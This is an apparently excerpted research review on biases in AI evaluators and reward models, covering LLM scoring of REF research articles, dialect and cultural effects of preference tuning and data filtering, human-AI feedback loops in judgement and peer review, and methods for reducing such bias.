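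Hofmann and colleagues found that models' stereotypes about AAL speakers were more negative than any human stereotypes about African Americans that experiments had recorded. The same difficulty affects this comparison, because the human studies measured attitudes to a racial group, while the models responded to a dialect. People, too, might have reacted more harshly to the dialect than to the name of the group.

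AlDahoul and colleagues based their scenarios on an experiment in which researchers emailed academics to request articles or datasets. Requesters with Nigerian or Pakistani names were less likely to receive articles than those with German names, and requesters at institutions in the Global South were less likely to receive datasets. The large models instead favored requesters from poorer countries, so they did not simply reproduce this human pattern. But the academics answered one email at a time and could ignore it, whereas the models had to choose between two people. When the models were given single requests, they showed no difference between requesters that could be compared with the human results.

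A fair comparison would give people and models the same items, instructions and scale. *Investigating Accent Bias in AI Intelligibility of L2 English Accents* partly does this by comparing how intelligible accented English is to human experts and to AI. The choice of human judges would also matter, since Queen Mary University of London's *Accent bias exists but people can resist the urge to discriminate* reports that people in positions of power can resist their accent bias when evaluating candidates.

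Auditors could find which stage of training produced a bias by repeating the test on the base model, as in the audit proposed for the journal-tier models. Vasu and colleagues tested only the chatbot version of Llama 3.1, but Meta has also released the base model. A base model may not follow instructions reliably, so the auditors would need to compare the probabilities it assigns to the ratings.

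## Large-scale comparisons of AI and expert scores for research

Swap experiments on AI models rarely include human judges scoring the same papers. The Research Excellence Framework (REF), the United Kingdom's national assessment of university research, allows a much larger comparison. In the 2021 round, 1,120 experts scored the articles and other work that universities submitted. The results direct about £14 billion of public funding, according to *Can Smaller Large Language Models Evaluate Research Quality?* (2025). The information scientists Mike Thelwall, Kayvan Kousha and their colleagues have since had ChatGPT score around 100,000 of the same articles. They only prompted it to score them, so any bias it shares with the experts probably comes from its general training.

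### A department's average in place of an article's score

The experts gave each article between one star (nationally recognised) and four stars (world leading) for originality, significance and rigour. Thelwall and Yang (2025) explain in *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* that the REF then destroyed these scores as a matter of policy. It published only the percentage of work at each level in each submission, which roughly corresponds to a university department.

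Researchers therefore give every article its department's average score. For example, if 90% of a department's articles received four stars and the rest received three, every article gets a score of 3.9 (Thelwall and Mohammadi, 2025, *Can Small and Reasoning Large Language Models Score Journal Articles for Research*). They give ChatGPT the REF's instructions to its experts and an article's title and abstract, and usually average its scores over several requests. Because ChatGPT gives three stars very often, they compare how it ranks the articles rather than the scores themselves.

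Using averages weakens correlations. If ChatGPT's scores depend on an article's quality but not otherwise on its department, then:

correlation with department averages = correlation with article scores × (standard deviation of department averages/standard deviation of article scores)

If the standard deviation were 0.7 stars for individual scores and 0.2 for department averages, a true correlation of 0.50 would appear as 0.14.

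Departments also differ in what they study, which can weaken a correlation or even make it negative. Thelwall and Kurt (2024), in *Research evaluation with ChatGPT*, mention an earlier result in which ChatGPT's scores correlated negatively with departments' scores in clinical medicine. According to *Do Large Language Models Favour Any Research Topics?*, ChatGPT had given relatively high scores to theoretical biology, such as genetics, and relatively low scores to studies of patients. A department of geneticists could therefore outrank a better department of clinicians, even if ChatGPT ranked the articles within each specialism correctly. The comparison could not reveal this, because all the articles from one department have the same substitute score.

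The REF also rates each department's research environment and publishes those ratings, so researchers can compare ChatGPT's scores with them directly instead of using a substitute. *Can ChatGPT evaluate research environments?* (2025) found correlations of 0.65 to 0.80 between ChatGPT's scores and the experts' in most fields. However, rating a department's environment is a different task from judging a single article, so these results do not show how well ChatGPT judges articles.

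In *Predicting article quality scores with machine learning*, Thelwall, Kousha and colleagues (2022) trained models on provisional REF scores for 84,966 articles, using inputs that included citations, journal names and words from the abstracts. The models' predictions correlated with the experts' scores at 0.56 in clinical medicine but only 0.07 in philosophy. Their errors tended to disadvantage high-scoring universities, because a wrong prediction can only lower the score of a four-star article. The researchers warned that such a model might learn to recognise the topics and methods of the strongest research groups, which would be undesirable even if its predictions were accurate. The REF destroyed the individual scores and the researchers had to delete their copies in May 2022, so nobody can now alter those scores and retrain the models to see which biases came from the experts.

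### Longer words and sentences

Kousha and Thelwall (2026), in *Which stylistic features fool ChatGPT research evaluations?*, compared the writing in 99,277 abstracts with ChatGPT's scores and the departments' averages. Their main measure of complexity was the Flesch-Kincaid grade, which estimates the years of American schooling that a reader needs:

grade = 0.39 × words per sentence + 11.8 × syllables per word - 15.59

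The table gives the number of REF fields, out of 34, with a statistically significant correlation in each direction:

| Feature of the abstract | ChatGPT: higher scores | ChatGPT: lower scores | Experts: higher scores | Experts: lower scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More complex | 23 | 1 | 9 | 6 |
| Longer | 22 | 7 | 3 | 12 |

Longer abstracts did not always score higher. In clinical medicine, shorter abstracts tended to get higher scores from ChatGPT (a correlation of -0.31), possibly because medical journals set strict word limits. Complexity was more consistently, though modestly, correlated with ChatGPT's scores. In engineering, its correlation was 0.215 with ChatGPT's scores and 0.073 with the experts' scores.

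The department averages alone could produce a gap that large, because they weaken the experts' correlation and leave ChatGPT's unchanged. In the earlier example, a true correlation of 0.215 for the experts would appear as 0.06.

Kousha and Thelwall partly addressed this with individual scores for 500 articles in each of six health and life science fields. Thelwall assigned these scores himself using the REF's criteria, though he is not an expert in any of the six fields. The average correlation across fields was 0.26 between complexity and ChatGPT's scores, and 0.09 between complexity and Thelwall's. Citation counts, which exist for every article, provide another check. In several biomedical and physical science fields, articles with more complex abstracts had higher ChatGPT scores but usually slightly fewer citations. The use of department averages can't explain either result.

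This is fairly good evidence that complex writing is more closely linked to ChatGPT's scores than to other measures of quality, but it doesn't show that complexity raises the scores. ChatGPT may favour technical research, which needs longer words, and it had only the abstracts, while the REF's experts had the whole articles. Giving ChatGPT a plain and a complex version of the same abstract would separate the effect of style from that of content. Kousha and Thelwall suggest that ChatGPT's training text may have included many weak, badly written manuscripts, which could have led it to associate plain grammar with poor research.

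### Authors writing in a second language

The study did not compare native and non-native writers, so any effect on people writing in a second language is an inference. If these second-language writers use shorter sentences and more common words, ChatGPT may rank their work below equally good research by native speakers. The REF's experts would be less likely to do so, and in some humanities fields they gave higher scores to departments with simpler abstracts.

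The effect could also go the other way. The Flesch-Kincaid formula counts words and syllables but not mistakes, so a clumsy abstract full of errors can have a high grade. Some second-language authors may write long sentences because these are common in their first language, or ask a chatbot to make their English sound more academic. All the articles came from UK universities, whose second-language authors may write differently from researchers elsewhere.

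In *Does ChatGPT score research quality differently by gender?*, Kousha and Thelwall (2026) analysed 89,744 REF articles that ChatGPT had scored without seeing the authors' names. Compared with the departments' averages, ChatGPT ranked articles with male first authors more favourably in 23 of the 34 fields. The differences were small and were statistically significant in only 13 fields, 11 of which favoured men. The complexity of the abstracts does not seem to explain this gap, because women's abstracts were more complex in 20 fields. A style that goes with high scores overall may therefore not predict which group ChatGPT favours.

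The department averages may have distorted this result too. Earlier research with individual REF scores found that replacing expert scores with citation-based ones would slightly favour women, but in the new study, men's articles had slightly higher citation rates in most fields. Kousha and Thelwall suspect that using averages reversed the direction of the gender difference, although the two studies also measured different things. They suggest that the remaining gap could reflect the topics and methods that men and women tend to choose, which are still visible when names are hidden.

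### Topics and methods

The experts' own scores varied with research method. *Terms in journal articles associating with high quality* (Thelwall, Kousha and colleagues, 2022) used temporary access to individual REF scores for 122,331 articles to find words that were unusually common at each score level. In several fields, articles containing words such as "qualitative", "interviews" and "themes" had lower scores. So did articles about education. The difference matters financially because the REF's funding formula at the time paid four times as much for four-star work as for three-star work, and nothing for work rated lower.

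The researchers offer three explanations for the lower scores. People who do qualitative studies may be less skilled, it may be harder for such studies to reach a world-leading standard, or experts may undervalue them. After reading some of the abstracts, the researchers noted that a study of a few people can offer useful insights but seldom a definitive finding. If so, the experts may have applied the criteria correctly, and any objection should be to the criteria. But the researchers also cite evidence that people used to large samples sometimes dismiss qualitative work for having few participants. Asking specialists in qualitative methods to score the same articles would help show whether this happened, though they might be partial to their own methods.

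Whether the lower scores are a bias also depends on what counts as the correct score. *Do Large Language Models Favour Any Research Topics?* suggests using the average or most common score from a large group of experts. By that standard, a model that reproduces a prejudice most experts share is unbiased. If the correct score is instead the article's real quality, the experts and the model could both be wrong in the same way.

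That study, from September 2026, had two openly available models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and Google's Gemma 3 27B, score 73,489 articles from 15 health and life science journals. Thelwall split the articles at the median score and compared the words in the two halves. For GPT-OSS:

| Word in title or abstract | Higher-scoring half | Lower-scoring half |
|---|---|---|
| virus | 8.7% | 3.2% |
| genes | 12.6% | 6.8% |
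| patients | 24.1% | 30.7% |
| questionnaire | 1.8% | 5.3% |
| students | 0.4% | 1.8% |

This difference could reflect quality, since more selective journals might publish more research on viruses, so Thelwall repeated the analysis within each journal. "Patients" was still associated with lower scores in six journals, and "students" in three. "We" was associated with higher scores in 11 journals. It had also been associated with higher expert scores in the REF, which Thelwall and colleagues attributed to the house style of prestigious journals. That explanation is less convincing when all the articles come from the same journal.

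GPT-OSS scores for qualitative research did not follow the experts' pattern. The words "qualitative", "interviews" and "themes" were each associated with higher GPT-OSS scores in one journal and with lower scores in none. The model's low scores for questionnaires are therefore not part of a general penalty for research that asks people questions.

Some country names were also associated with higher or lower scores. Articles mentioning Romania or Saudi Arabia had lower GPT-OSS scores in two journals each, and those mentioning China had higher scores in two. GPT-OSS also scored articles mentioning China higher, relative to its other scores, than Gemma did. The articles may have differed in topic and method as well as country, so these results don't show that the name itself affected the score.

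No expert scores were available for these articles, but comparing the two models provides some evidence of bias. GPT-OSS gave relatively high scores to research on viruses, and Gemma to research on machine learning. Since both scored the same articles by the same criteria, at least one must have favoured a topic for reasons other than quality. Where the models agreed, as they did about questionnaires, the comparison can't show whether they share a bias or the research really differs in quality.

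### Differences between countries and fields

Thelwall and Kurt tested more directly for differences by country. They had GPT-4o-mini score 117,650 articles from 26 fields, published in five years between 2003 and 2023. They estimated the separate effects of publication year, the length of the title and abstract, and the first author's country. Together, these factors explained an average of 12% of the variation in scores within a field.

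Newer articles scored higher in every field, perhaps because the model rated the originality of older work by present-day standards. Articles with longer abstracts scored higher in all 26 fields. Among the ten countries with the most articles, English-speaking countries had no clear advantage over Italy, France and Germany, and the UK did not score highest even though the criteria were British.

This is some evidence against a simple preference for English-speaking countries, but it does not rule out a geographic bias. Thelwall and Kurt compared each of the ten countries with the rest of the world combined, and most scored higher, with India the main exception. Countries with smaller research systems, where a disadvantage might be greatest, were all in the comparison group. The ten countries may produce better research on average because they spend more on it, or the model may give higher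 scores to work on the questions that their researchers ask.

The lowest-scoring journals in veterinary science, medicine, and agricultural and biological sciences came disproportionately from countries where English is not the main language. Some of their articles were not in English and had translated titles and abstracts. But many of these journals had few citations, and some of their articles were summaries for local practitioners, such as an overview of dental disease in pet rabbits. Language, purpose and quality varied together, so the low scores cannot be attributed to any one of them.

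Veterinary science also had the lowest average score of any field, while biochemistry, neuroscience and mathematics had the highest. Publishing norms may explain part of the gap, since veterinary journals print many case reports and practical guides with short abstracts. Some of these papers may also be of lower quality as the REF defines it, because a guide for practitioners need not contain anything original. Bias may also contribute, if models generally give higher scores to research on genes and cells than to equally good research on patients.

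Thelwall and Kurt recommend dividing each score by the average for its field and year. This makes fields comparable without anyone having to decide why their averages differ, but it removes real differences in quality along with bias. It also doesn't correct bias within a field, such as a preference for one method over another.

### Which researchers language models recommend

Language models can also influence which research people read. In *Who Gets Recommended?*, Tian, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and the Chinese model GLM-4 to name 50 important papers and 50 important scholars in each of four areas of AI. They compared the answers with lists they had compiled from citation counts and their own screening.

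The models did not recommend a significantly higher share of scholars from developed countries than the lists contained. The share from developing countries was slightly but not significantly higher. Tian and colleagues contrast this with human citation patterns, in which researchers from developing countries receive fewer citations than those from developed countries who do similar work.

The contrast is weaker than it appears, because the comparison lists were based largely on citations. A model that had learned the human bias would produce a similar list and pass the test. *A Global South Strategy for Evaluating Research Value with ChatGPT* (2025) argues that citation counts mostly reflect the interests of richer countries, partly because citation databases focus on English-language publications. Tian and colleagues also rejected recommended papers with fewer than 100 citations, which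 could have excluded good work from countries whose researchers are cited less often.

The recommendations were also very inaccurate, with precision (the share counted as correct) of 20% for Claude, 15% for GPT-4o and 3% for GLM. The lists were short, so only large differences between them would be statistically significant. If 80% of the scholars on a list of 50 came from developed countries, the share on a second list of 50 would have to differ by about 16 percentage points.

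*Who Gets Cited?* (2025) summarises studies in which models wrote reference lists. The models strongly favoured highly cited papers from prestigious journals, but showed less country bias than human citations do. A preference for highly cited papers could still disadvantage countries whose work is under-cited, even if the author's country doesn't directly affect the model's choices.

*Leveraging LLM-based agents for social science research* (2025) simulated a community of researchers in which language models chose what to cite. Hiding authors' names and countries did not necessarily spread citations more evenly between countries. Countries with many researchers supply more of the papers available to cite, so they can dominate the reference lists even when a model is not biased toward them.

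## Effects on AI output and on later human judgement

Developers use AI evaluators' scores to train chatbots and to choose training text for language models, and people who see the scores may adjust their own judgement. Researchers have measured these effects in trained models, text collections and laboratory tasks, but have rarely measured how they affect real students, job applicants or authors.

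### How training enlarges a small difference in reward

To train a chatbot with a reward model, a developer has the chatbot write many answers and adjusts it to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the chatbot close to its starting point. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) gives the usual goal, which training tries to maximise:

average reward - (1/η) × distance from the starting model

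The distance is the KL divergence, a measure of how much the chatbot's probabilities have changed, and a larger η means a weaker penalty. For any two answers to the same question, the best solution is:

odds of A over B after training = odds before training × exp(η × (r(A) - r(B)))

Suppose that the starting model is equally likely to give a good answer in standard English or in another dialect, and that annotators slightly prefer the standard version. The last three columns show how often the trained chatbot would use standard English:

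| Lead in reward | Annotators choosing standard English | η = 1 | η = 5 | η = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55% | 55% | 73% | 88% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 62% | 92% | 99.3% |
| 1.0 | 73% | 73% | 99.3% | over 99.9% |

At η = 1 the chatbot reproduces the split in the annotators' preferences, and at higher values it exaggerates that split. With no penalty, the answer with the highest reward gets all the probability, even if its lead is tiny. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) calls this preference collapse and cites evidence that it does the most harm to groups that are poorly represented in the preference data.

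The result also depends on how often the starting model uses the dialect, because training multiplies the starting odds. If that model used the dialect in one answer out of 100, a lead of 0.2 points at η = 10 would cut this to about one in 730.

Annotators may reinforce those habits. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites research in which annotators favoured answers to which base models already assigned high probability, even when the alternatives were equally correct. A perfectly accurate reward model would learn this preference for conventional answers, and collecting more preference data would not remove it. The paper also notes that a loss of variety is not inevitable, since some models produce output more varied than the text they are meant to match.

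By this reasoning, a chatbot trained with the reward models that scored machine-translated AAL answers below WME ones could produce almost no AAL. Mire and colleagues did not train such a chatbot, so this remains a prediction.

### Dialects, languages and opinions after chatbot training

In *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, Ryan, Held and Yang (2024) compared two base models, Llama 2 and Mistral, with four chatbots built on them. Developers had trained the chatbots first by *supervised fine-tuning*, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, and then by *preference tuning*, in which it learns from choices between answers.

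One study tested how well language models handle dialects, using transcripts of a game in which one player gives hints and another guesses a secret word. The players spoke American, Indian or Nigerian English, and the models had to guess the word. Base models were right about 5% to 8% of the time in every dialect. In one chatbot built on Mistral, supervised fine-tuning raised accuracy by 29.3 percentage points for American English, 20.3 for Nigerian and 15.2 for Indian. Across all the models, the gap between dialects grew from about 1 point to as much as 17.1.

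Performance improved for every group, but most for Americans. The gap may have grown partly because the models became able to play the game, since a model that nearly always fails has little room to show a gap. Preference tuning changed the results much less than supervised fine-tuning did. For three of the four chatbots, the preferences also came from GPT-4 rather than people. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about biased human choices between answers.

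The training often improved accuracy in other languages, although the developers were mostly aiming at English. In a reading comprehension test covering nine languages, accuracy rose in most of them and never fell significantly. Results on a second test, finding an answer in a passage, depended on the training examples. Tülu, a chatbot for which 13.1% of the examples were not in English, improved in six languages. Zephyr, trained on examples that were 99.9% English, got significantly worse in six of the nine. All four chatbots lost accuracy in Bengali, the language of only 71 of Tülu's more than a million examples.

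Ryan and colleagues also compared the models' answers with opinion surveys from seven countries. Training moved every model towards American opinion relative to opinion in Jordan, China and Nigeria, but not relative to opinion in Germany or Australia. Llama 2's answers had matched Nigerian opinion 2.5 points more than American opinion, but the chatbot version's answers matched American opinion 3.5 points more.

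A chatbot does not always adopt the bias of the reward model used to train it. Ryan and colleagues had a reward model called Starling score 181 countries as answers to 554 questions, such as which country has the best flag. Its ranking closely matched how Americans had rated countries in a 2017 poll (a correlation of 0.93 across the countries in both lists). But the chatbot trained with Starling did not share this ranking and stayed close to its base model. The researchers suggest that questions about countries rarely came up during training, so the reward model had little chance to influence those answers.

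Newer research fits both findings. *Value Drifts* (2025) found that standard preference tuning did little to alter the values models had learned from example answers. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) separated topics the training covered from topics it left out. For a Qwen3 base model, its measure of amplification was positive on covered topics (4.0 to 11.6) and negative on the rest.

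The direction of change also varies between models. *Whose Norms?* (2026) compared base models with their chatbot versions in situations where a cultural norm conflicts with a personal preference. Training made Llama, and to a lesser extent Qwen, more likely to allow the preference, while DeepSeek and Mistral became more likely to follow the norm.

*DiSCo* (Arora, Saraogi and colleagues, 2026) tested six more recent chatbots on 304 everyday questions about food, family and leisure. Each question had four reasonable answers, each from a different culture, and the full set covered twelve cultures. After adjustment for how often each culture appeared, British and American answers together made up about 35% of the models' choices, compared with 17% under an even split. Ethiopian and Northern Nigerian answers made up 3% each.

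Telling the models where the user lived and asking for a locally appropriate choice helped, but in all six models it widened the gap between well-resourced cultures, such as the UK and South Korea, and poorly resourced ones, such as Ethiopia. Arora and colleagues did not test base models, so the preference could come from training on general text, example answers or human choices. A default to British food may annoy someone in Addis Ababa, but neither they nor Ryan and colleagues followed users to measure whether people received worse advice or lost an opportunity.

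### Filters that choose training text

Before training a language model, developers discard most of the web pages they have collected, often using a model that scores each page's quality. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt the filter OpenAI used for GPT-3. The filter learned to distinguish "high-quality" text, taken from Wikipedia, books and web pages popular on Reddit, from random web pages. The labels reflected what editors, publishers and Reddit users had chosen to write or share, not ratings of individual pages.

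The researchers applied the filter to 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high-school newspapers. Articles from larger schools in wealthier, more urban and better-educated areas received higher scores. Each effect was modest. On a scale from 0 to 100, a doubling of local home values was associated with one extra point, as was a rise of 17 percentage points in the share of adults with degrees.

The effects add up, however. Suppose a school in an entirely urban county has four times as many students as one in an entirely rural county, and is in an area where homes cost four times as much and 60% of adults have degrees instead of 20%. By the published estimates, the urban school's newspaper would score about 12 points higher. Even so, the measured characteristics explained only 14% of the variation between schools.

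Subject matter had much larger effects. Among opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food. The comparison of schools did not account for subject matter, so rural school newspapers may have scored lower partly because they covered different topics.

Gururangan and colleagues also ran the filter on the same collection of TOEFL essays that Gayed later used. Its scores bore little relation to the examiners' marks, with a correlation of 0.12, and depended far more on which question the writer was answering.

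More recent filters try to measure educational value. *GneissWeb* (2025) describes how one of them produced FineWeb-Edu, a widely used dataset. The developers prompted a Llama model to rate sample pages, trained a classifier to predict those ratings, and used it to keep 1.3 trillion of 15 trillion tokens. Human raters could have influenced the ratings only through Llama's training.

Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, used software to look for AAL in twelve such collections. It identified 0.03% of documents in FineWeb as AAL, but only 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, about a thirtieth as much. In a separate test on web pages, 13 of 16 filters were more likely to remove AAL texts than WME texts.

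These figures are weaker evidence of dialect bias than they appear. A filter for educational text should remove song lyrics and casual chat in any dialect, and the AAL and WME pages differed in content. Genre clearly mattered, since 11 of the 16 filters favoured transcribed AAL conversations over AAL tweets and lyrics. The software also often mislabelled text as AAL. When AAL speakers checked a sample of the text it had identified as AAL in another collection, C4, they recognised features of the dialect in fewer than half. Running the filters on the same lesson written in both dialects would better separate the effect of dialect from that of content.

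Keeping more text with features of African American Language (AAL) in training data would not always help AAL speakers. Deas and colleagues asked annotators to assess such texts from C4, a web corpus used to train language models. The annotators thought that 51% of the texts were unlikely to be by a native speaker and that about a quarter reinforced stereotypes.

Differences between regions and languages are even harder to trace to a filter. *FineWeb-CLaR* (2026) found that the amount of text on cultural topics in the FineWeb collections varies more than a hundredfold between regions, but much of this variation must already exist on the web. *propella-1* (2026) compared six European languages after identical processing and found different mixes of content. It warns that a single quality threshold may be too strict for some languages and too lenient for others, the same problem that Zhou and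 colleagues found with reward models. Educational value, though, differed less between the languages than advertising content did.

These audits show whose writing a filter favours. The effect on a language model trained on the filtered text is inferred, because none of the audits compared how well models trained on filtered and unfiltered text handle a dialect.

### People who learn from a biased AI

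In the simple models of label bias, human judgement stays fixed while an AI system learns from it. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, tested whether seeing the system's answers changes people's judgement. They showed 50 people brief images of twelve faces and asked whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the images were more sad. The researchers trained an image classifier on the 5,000 answers, then had 50 new people do the task alongside it.

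| Stage | Judged "more sad" |
|---|---|
| First group of people | 53.1% |
| AI trained on their answers | 65.3% |
| New group, before seeing the AI's answers | 49.9% |
| New group, average while using the AI | 56.3% |
| New group, final block of trials | 61.4% |

The new participants judged each image before they saw the AI's answer, and the table counts those first judgements. They had therefore taken on the bias themselves and were not just deferring to the AI on each image.

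The AI enlarged the bias because its labels were noisy. When the researchers trained it on correct labels and switched 3% of them to "more sad", its bias was also 3 points. When they used random labels with the same slight bias, it called every image sad. If the labels carry no information about an image, a model is most accurate when it always predicts the more common answer. Removing noise had a similar effect in the worked example of selection.

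In a parallel experiment, people who had studied the first group's answers took the AI's place, and the final group's share of "more sad" answers did not change significantly (50.6% before the interaction and 51.5% during it). Part of the difference came from what participants believed about their partner. When they believed that the AI was a person, their share of "more sad" answers still rose, but only to 55.3% in the final block.

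An AI can also improve human judgement. In another task, participants estimated how many dots on a screen were moving to the right. Those who had worked with an accurate algorithm made smaller errors when they later worked alone.

A third experiment used Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator. When prompted for pictures of a financial manager, it produced white men 85% of the time. Participants were shown six faces and picked a white man as the most likely financial manager in 32.4% of trials before seeing such pictures and 38.2% afterwards. A control group that saw abstract patterns showed no significant change.

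Glickman and Sharot measured one cycle of the feedback loop. They did not train a second AI on the shifted judgements, so the idea that the bias would keep growing is a projection. They also don't know how long the effect on people lasts. Judging faces for half a second differs greatly from marking an essay with a rubric, and none of the participants in these experiments were examiners or recruiters. Cowgill's field experiment followed real job applicants, but the algorithm it tested widened access.

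### AI reviewers and the range of criticism

Peer review may already be going through a similar loop, because many reviewers now use language models. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 75,800 reviews of papers submitted to ICLR 2026. Detection software classed 21% of them as fully AI-generated. Across different papers, those reviews were slightly more alike than the rest were (an average similarity of 0.486 against 0.467).

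The difference was larger in a simulation in which AI agents reviewed 60 of the papers. Similarity between reviews of the same paper was 0.882 for the agents and 0.811 for the human reviewers. Some stock questions, such as how a method handles a certain case, appeared in more than a fifth of one model's reviews.

Baumann and colleagues argue that this matters because models trained on similar data tend to make the same mistakes, so their errors do not average out. The same was true of Arbuzov's panels of judges.

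Similar wording does not prove that two reviews make the same criticisms. Gusev (2026), in *Twice-Told Critiques*, used a language model to list the problems that each review raised and then measured:

overlap = problems raised by both reviews/problems raised by the review with fewer

Average overlap between reviews of the same ICLR paper rose from 12.0% for the 2026 conference to 21.3% for 2027. A third review added 5.46 new problems on average, down from 6.12. Pairs of reviews that a detector flagged as AI-written overlapped 4.5 percentage points more than unflagged pairs for the same paper.

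Overlap also rose among unflagged pairs, from 10.8% to 14.5%. Some of those reviewers may have used AI without leaving signs of it. Gusev does not claim that AI caused the overall rise, and people who rely on AI may differ from other reviewers in experience or effort. More overlap is not always bad, since two careful reviewers should both notice a fatal error.

The best evidence about decisions comes from a randomised experiment at ICML 2026, another large machine-learning conference. Organisers assigned some papers and reviewers either to a ban on language models or to a policy that let reviewers use them to understand papers and polish text. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports almost identical acceptance rates (27.0% and 26.5%) and average scores (3.31 and 3.32) under the two policies.

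Many reviewers broke the rules, which would have made the two groups more alike. In a survey, 22.5% of those under the ban admitted using a language model, and 36.5% of those under the looser policy admitted using one in a forbidden way. The experiment also did not test the case that worries Baumann and colleagues most, in which an AI makes the judgement itself.

Evaluators trained on human reviews may reduce variety the most. *ScholarPeer* (2026) scored the diversity of several reviews of the same paper at 0.43 for human committees, up to 0.31 for prompted systems, and 0.01 to 0.02 for models fine-tuned to write reviews. *When AI Reviews Train AI Reviewers* (2026) trained models on AI-written reviews and found that their ratings clustered more closely and their comments became more alike. The study covered only two rounds of training with one family of models, and it does not claim that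 this loss of variety is inevitable.

### Which papers and authors would gain or lose

A less varied panel could change which research gets published. *Homogenization or Epistemic Pluralism*, presented at a sociology conference in August 2026, used data from a major computer science conference to simulate panels with different proportions of AI reviewers. As the proportion rose, decisions became more positive and shifted toward applied topics and away from foundational and critical work. These decisions were simulated, and no conference has yet reported such a shift in the papers it accepted.

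Authors may also start writing for AI reviewers. Baumann and colleagues had language models rewrite 60 papers without adding experiments, for about $0.25 each. AI reviewers' scores rose by an average of 0.45 points on a ten-point scale, and the introductions and abstracts became 6.5% more similar to one another. The researchers predict that scientific writing will converge if the practice spreads, but they measured only those 60 papers.

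The effects on authors who write in a second language could be good or bad. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) found that nearly all of twelve models criticised clarity less often than human reviewers did, which might spare these authors some unfair comments. A quick rewrite to polish the wording might also help them with an AI reviewer, but Lepp and Smith's interviews suggest that polished wording can count against them with a human one.

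So far, real review scores offer little evidence that AI-assisted writing raises a paper's ratings. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) examined accepted papers from ICLR 2024 and 2025 and found no significant difference in ratings between those written with AI help and those written without it. However, a sample of accepted papers is poorly suited to detecting unfair rejections.

Kim and colleagues report outcomes from ICML including scores, decisions and review quality, but not authors' countries or topics. Two policies can accept the same share of papers while favouring different people. Comparing acceptance rates by country, topic and style of English across the randomised groups would show whether any real authors had lost a place because reviewers had AI help.

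## Tests of methods for reducing the bias

Researchers have tried to reduce bias when collecting labels, training a model, presenting items to it, and using its scores, often with small gains. Most tests measure agreement with a chosen group of people, not accuracy against an independent standard of quality.

### Labels from a wider range of raters

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries to talk to 21 language models and rate their answers. Many of the 8,011 conversations are about values or controversial subjects.

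To test how much the choice of raters matters, the researchers simulated choosing one model for everyone. They drew a group of raters at random, picked the model the group liked best, and checked how well it suited other people. Groups of 100 American men tended to pick models that suited the US population less well than those picked by groups from the full US sample. Groups of 100 White Americans picked models that suited the population as a whole well but left non-White Americans worse off.

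The experiment involved choosing between finished models, so it can't show whether a reward model trained on PRISM would be less biased. The raters came from many countries, but they all took part in English, and more than 40% were from the US or UK, as Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) point out in *PLURAL*.

A later dataset, Community Alignment, contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and 66% of the comparisons are in languages other than English. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), which describes the dataset, argues that recruiting more varied raters is not enough if the answers they compare are all alike. For example, when a user tells a chatbot about a loss, some people would prefer a reply that appeals to religious faith, and others a secular one. If every answer is secular,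 raters cannot express a preference for a religious one. Similarly, the same-author test of Scientific Judge could not reveal a bonus for an author's country, because the bonus cancelled out.

To reduce the bias, the researchers had one model write four answers together, with an instruction to represent diverse values. This raised the share of sets with an answer that reflected traditional values to 60%, from only 15% when models wrote the four answers independently. The researchers then trained Llama chatbots to favour particular values, using questions from PRISM. Chatbots trained on independently written answers beat their original versions only about half of the time, while those trained on the deliberately varied answers won about 70% to 90% of comparisons.

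A judge based on GPT-4o both labelled the training answers and decided these contests. The test therefore shows that varied answers make a preference easier to learn, not that people in Brazil or India liked the results. It also suggests that recruiting speakers of African American Language (AAL) as raters will teach a reward model little about AAL if every answer they compare is in White Mainstream English.

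Agarwal and colleagues used a survey of values with nationally representative samples in 92 countries instead of recruiting raters. For 100 respondents in each of 20 countries, they had language models turn the survey answers into requests for advice, each with one reply that fitted the respondent's values and one that did not. They trained a Llama chatbot on the examples for one country at a time. Its answers moved closer to that country's results in a separate study of cultural values, with errors up to 27.7% smaller than those of competing methods. Language models wrote all the examples, in English, so the examples may also reflect those models' assumptions about each country.

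*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence that changing the raters changes the model. The researchers had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate chatbot answers on gender-related topics, then trained separate copies of seven models on equal numbers of ratings from different groups. Training on women's ratings reduced toxicity by 3.4 percentage points more than training on men's. Training on liberals' ratings improved emotional awareness by 5.0 points more than training on conservatives'.

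This is close to the test of inheritance described at the start, in which researchers change only the labels. However, each person rated just five answers, so the groups may not have rated exactly the same ones. The study concerns raters' gender, politics and ethnicity, and nobody appears to have run an equivalent experiment on bias against a dialect or a country's research.

### Telling raters about a text's dialect

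A cheaper approach is to give the existing raters more information. In the experiment by Sap, Card and colleagues, raters who were told a tweet's likely dialect were less likely to call it offensive.

The experiment measured only the raters' answers. Nobody trained a classifier on the new labels, so the effect on a model is unknown. The method also does not correct any bias from the search terms used to collect the tweets, and it could lead raters to excuse posts that are abusive. Comparing the raters' new labels with those of AAL speakers would help show whether the raters had become more accurate or just more lenient.

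Replacing the raters may not have the same effect as informing them. In one of its experiments, *Annotators with Attitudes* found no significant difference between Black and White raters in how offensive they considered AAL tweets, so recruiting by race alone could leave the labels largely unchanged.

### Comparing papers within a field and year

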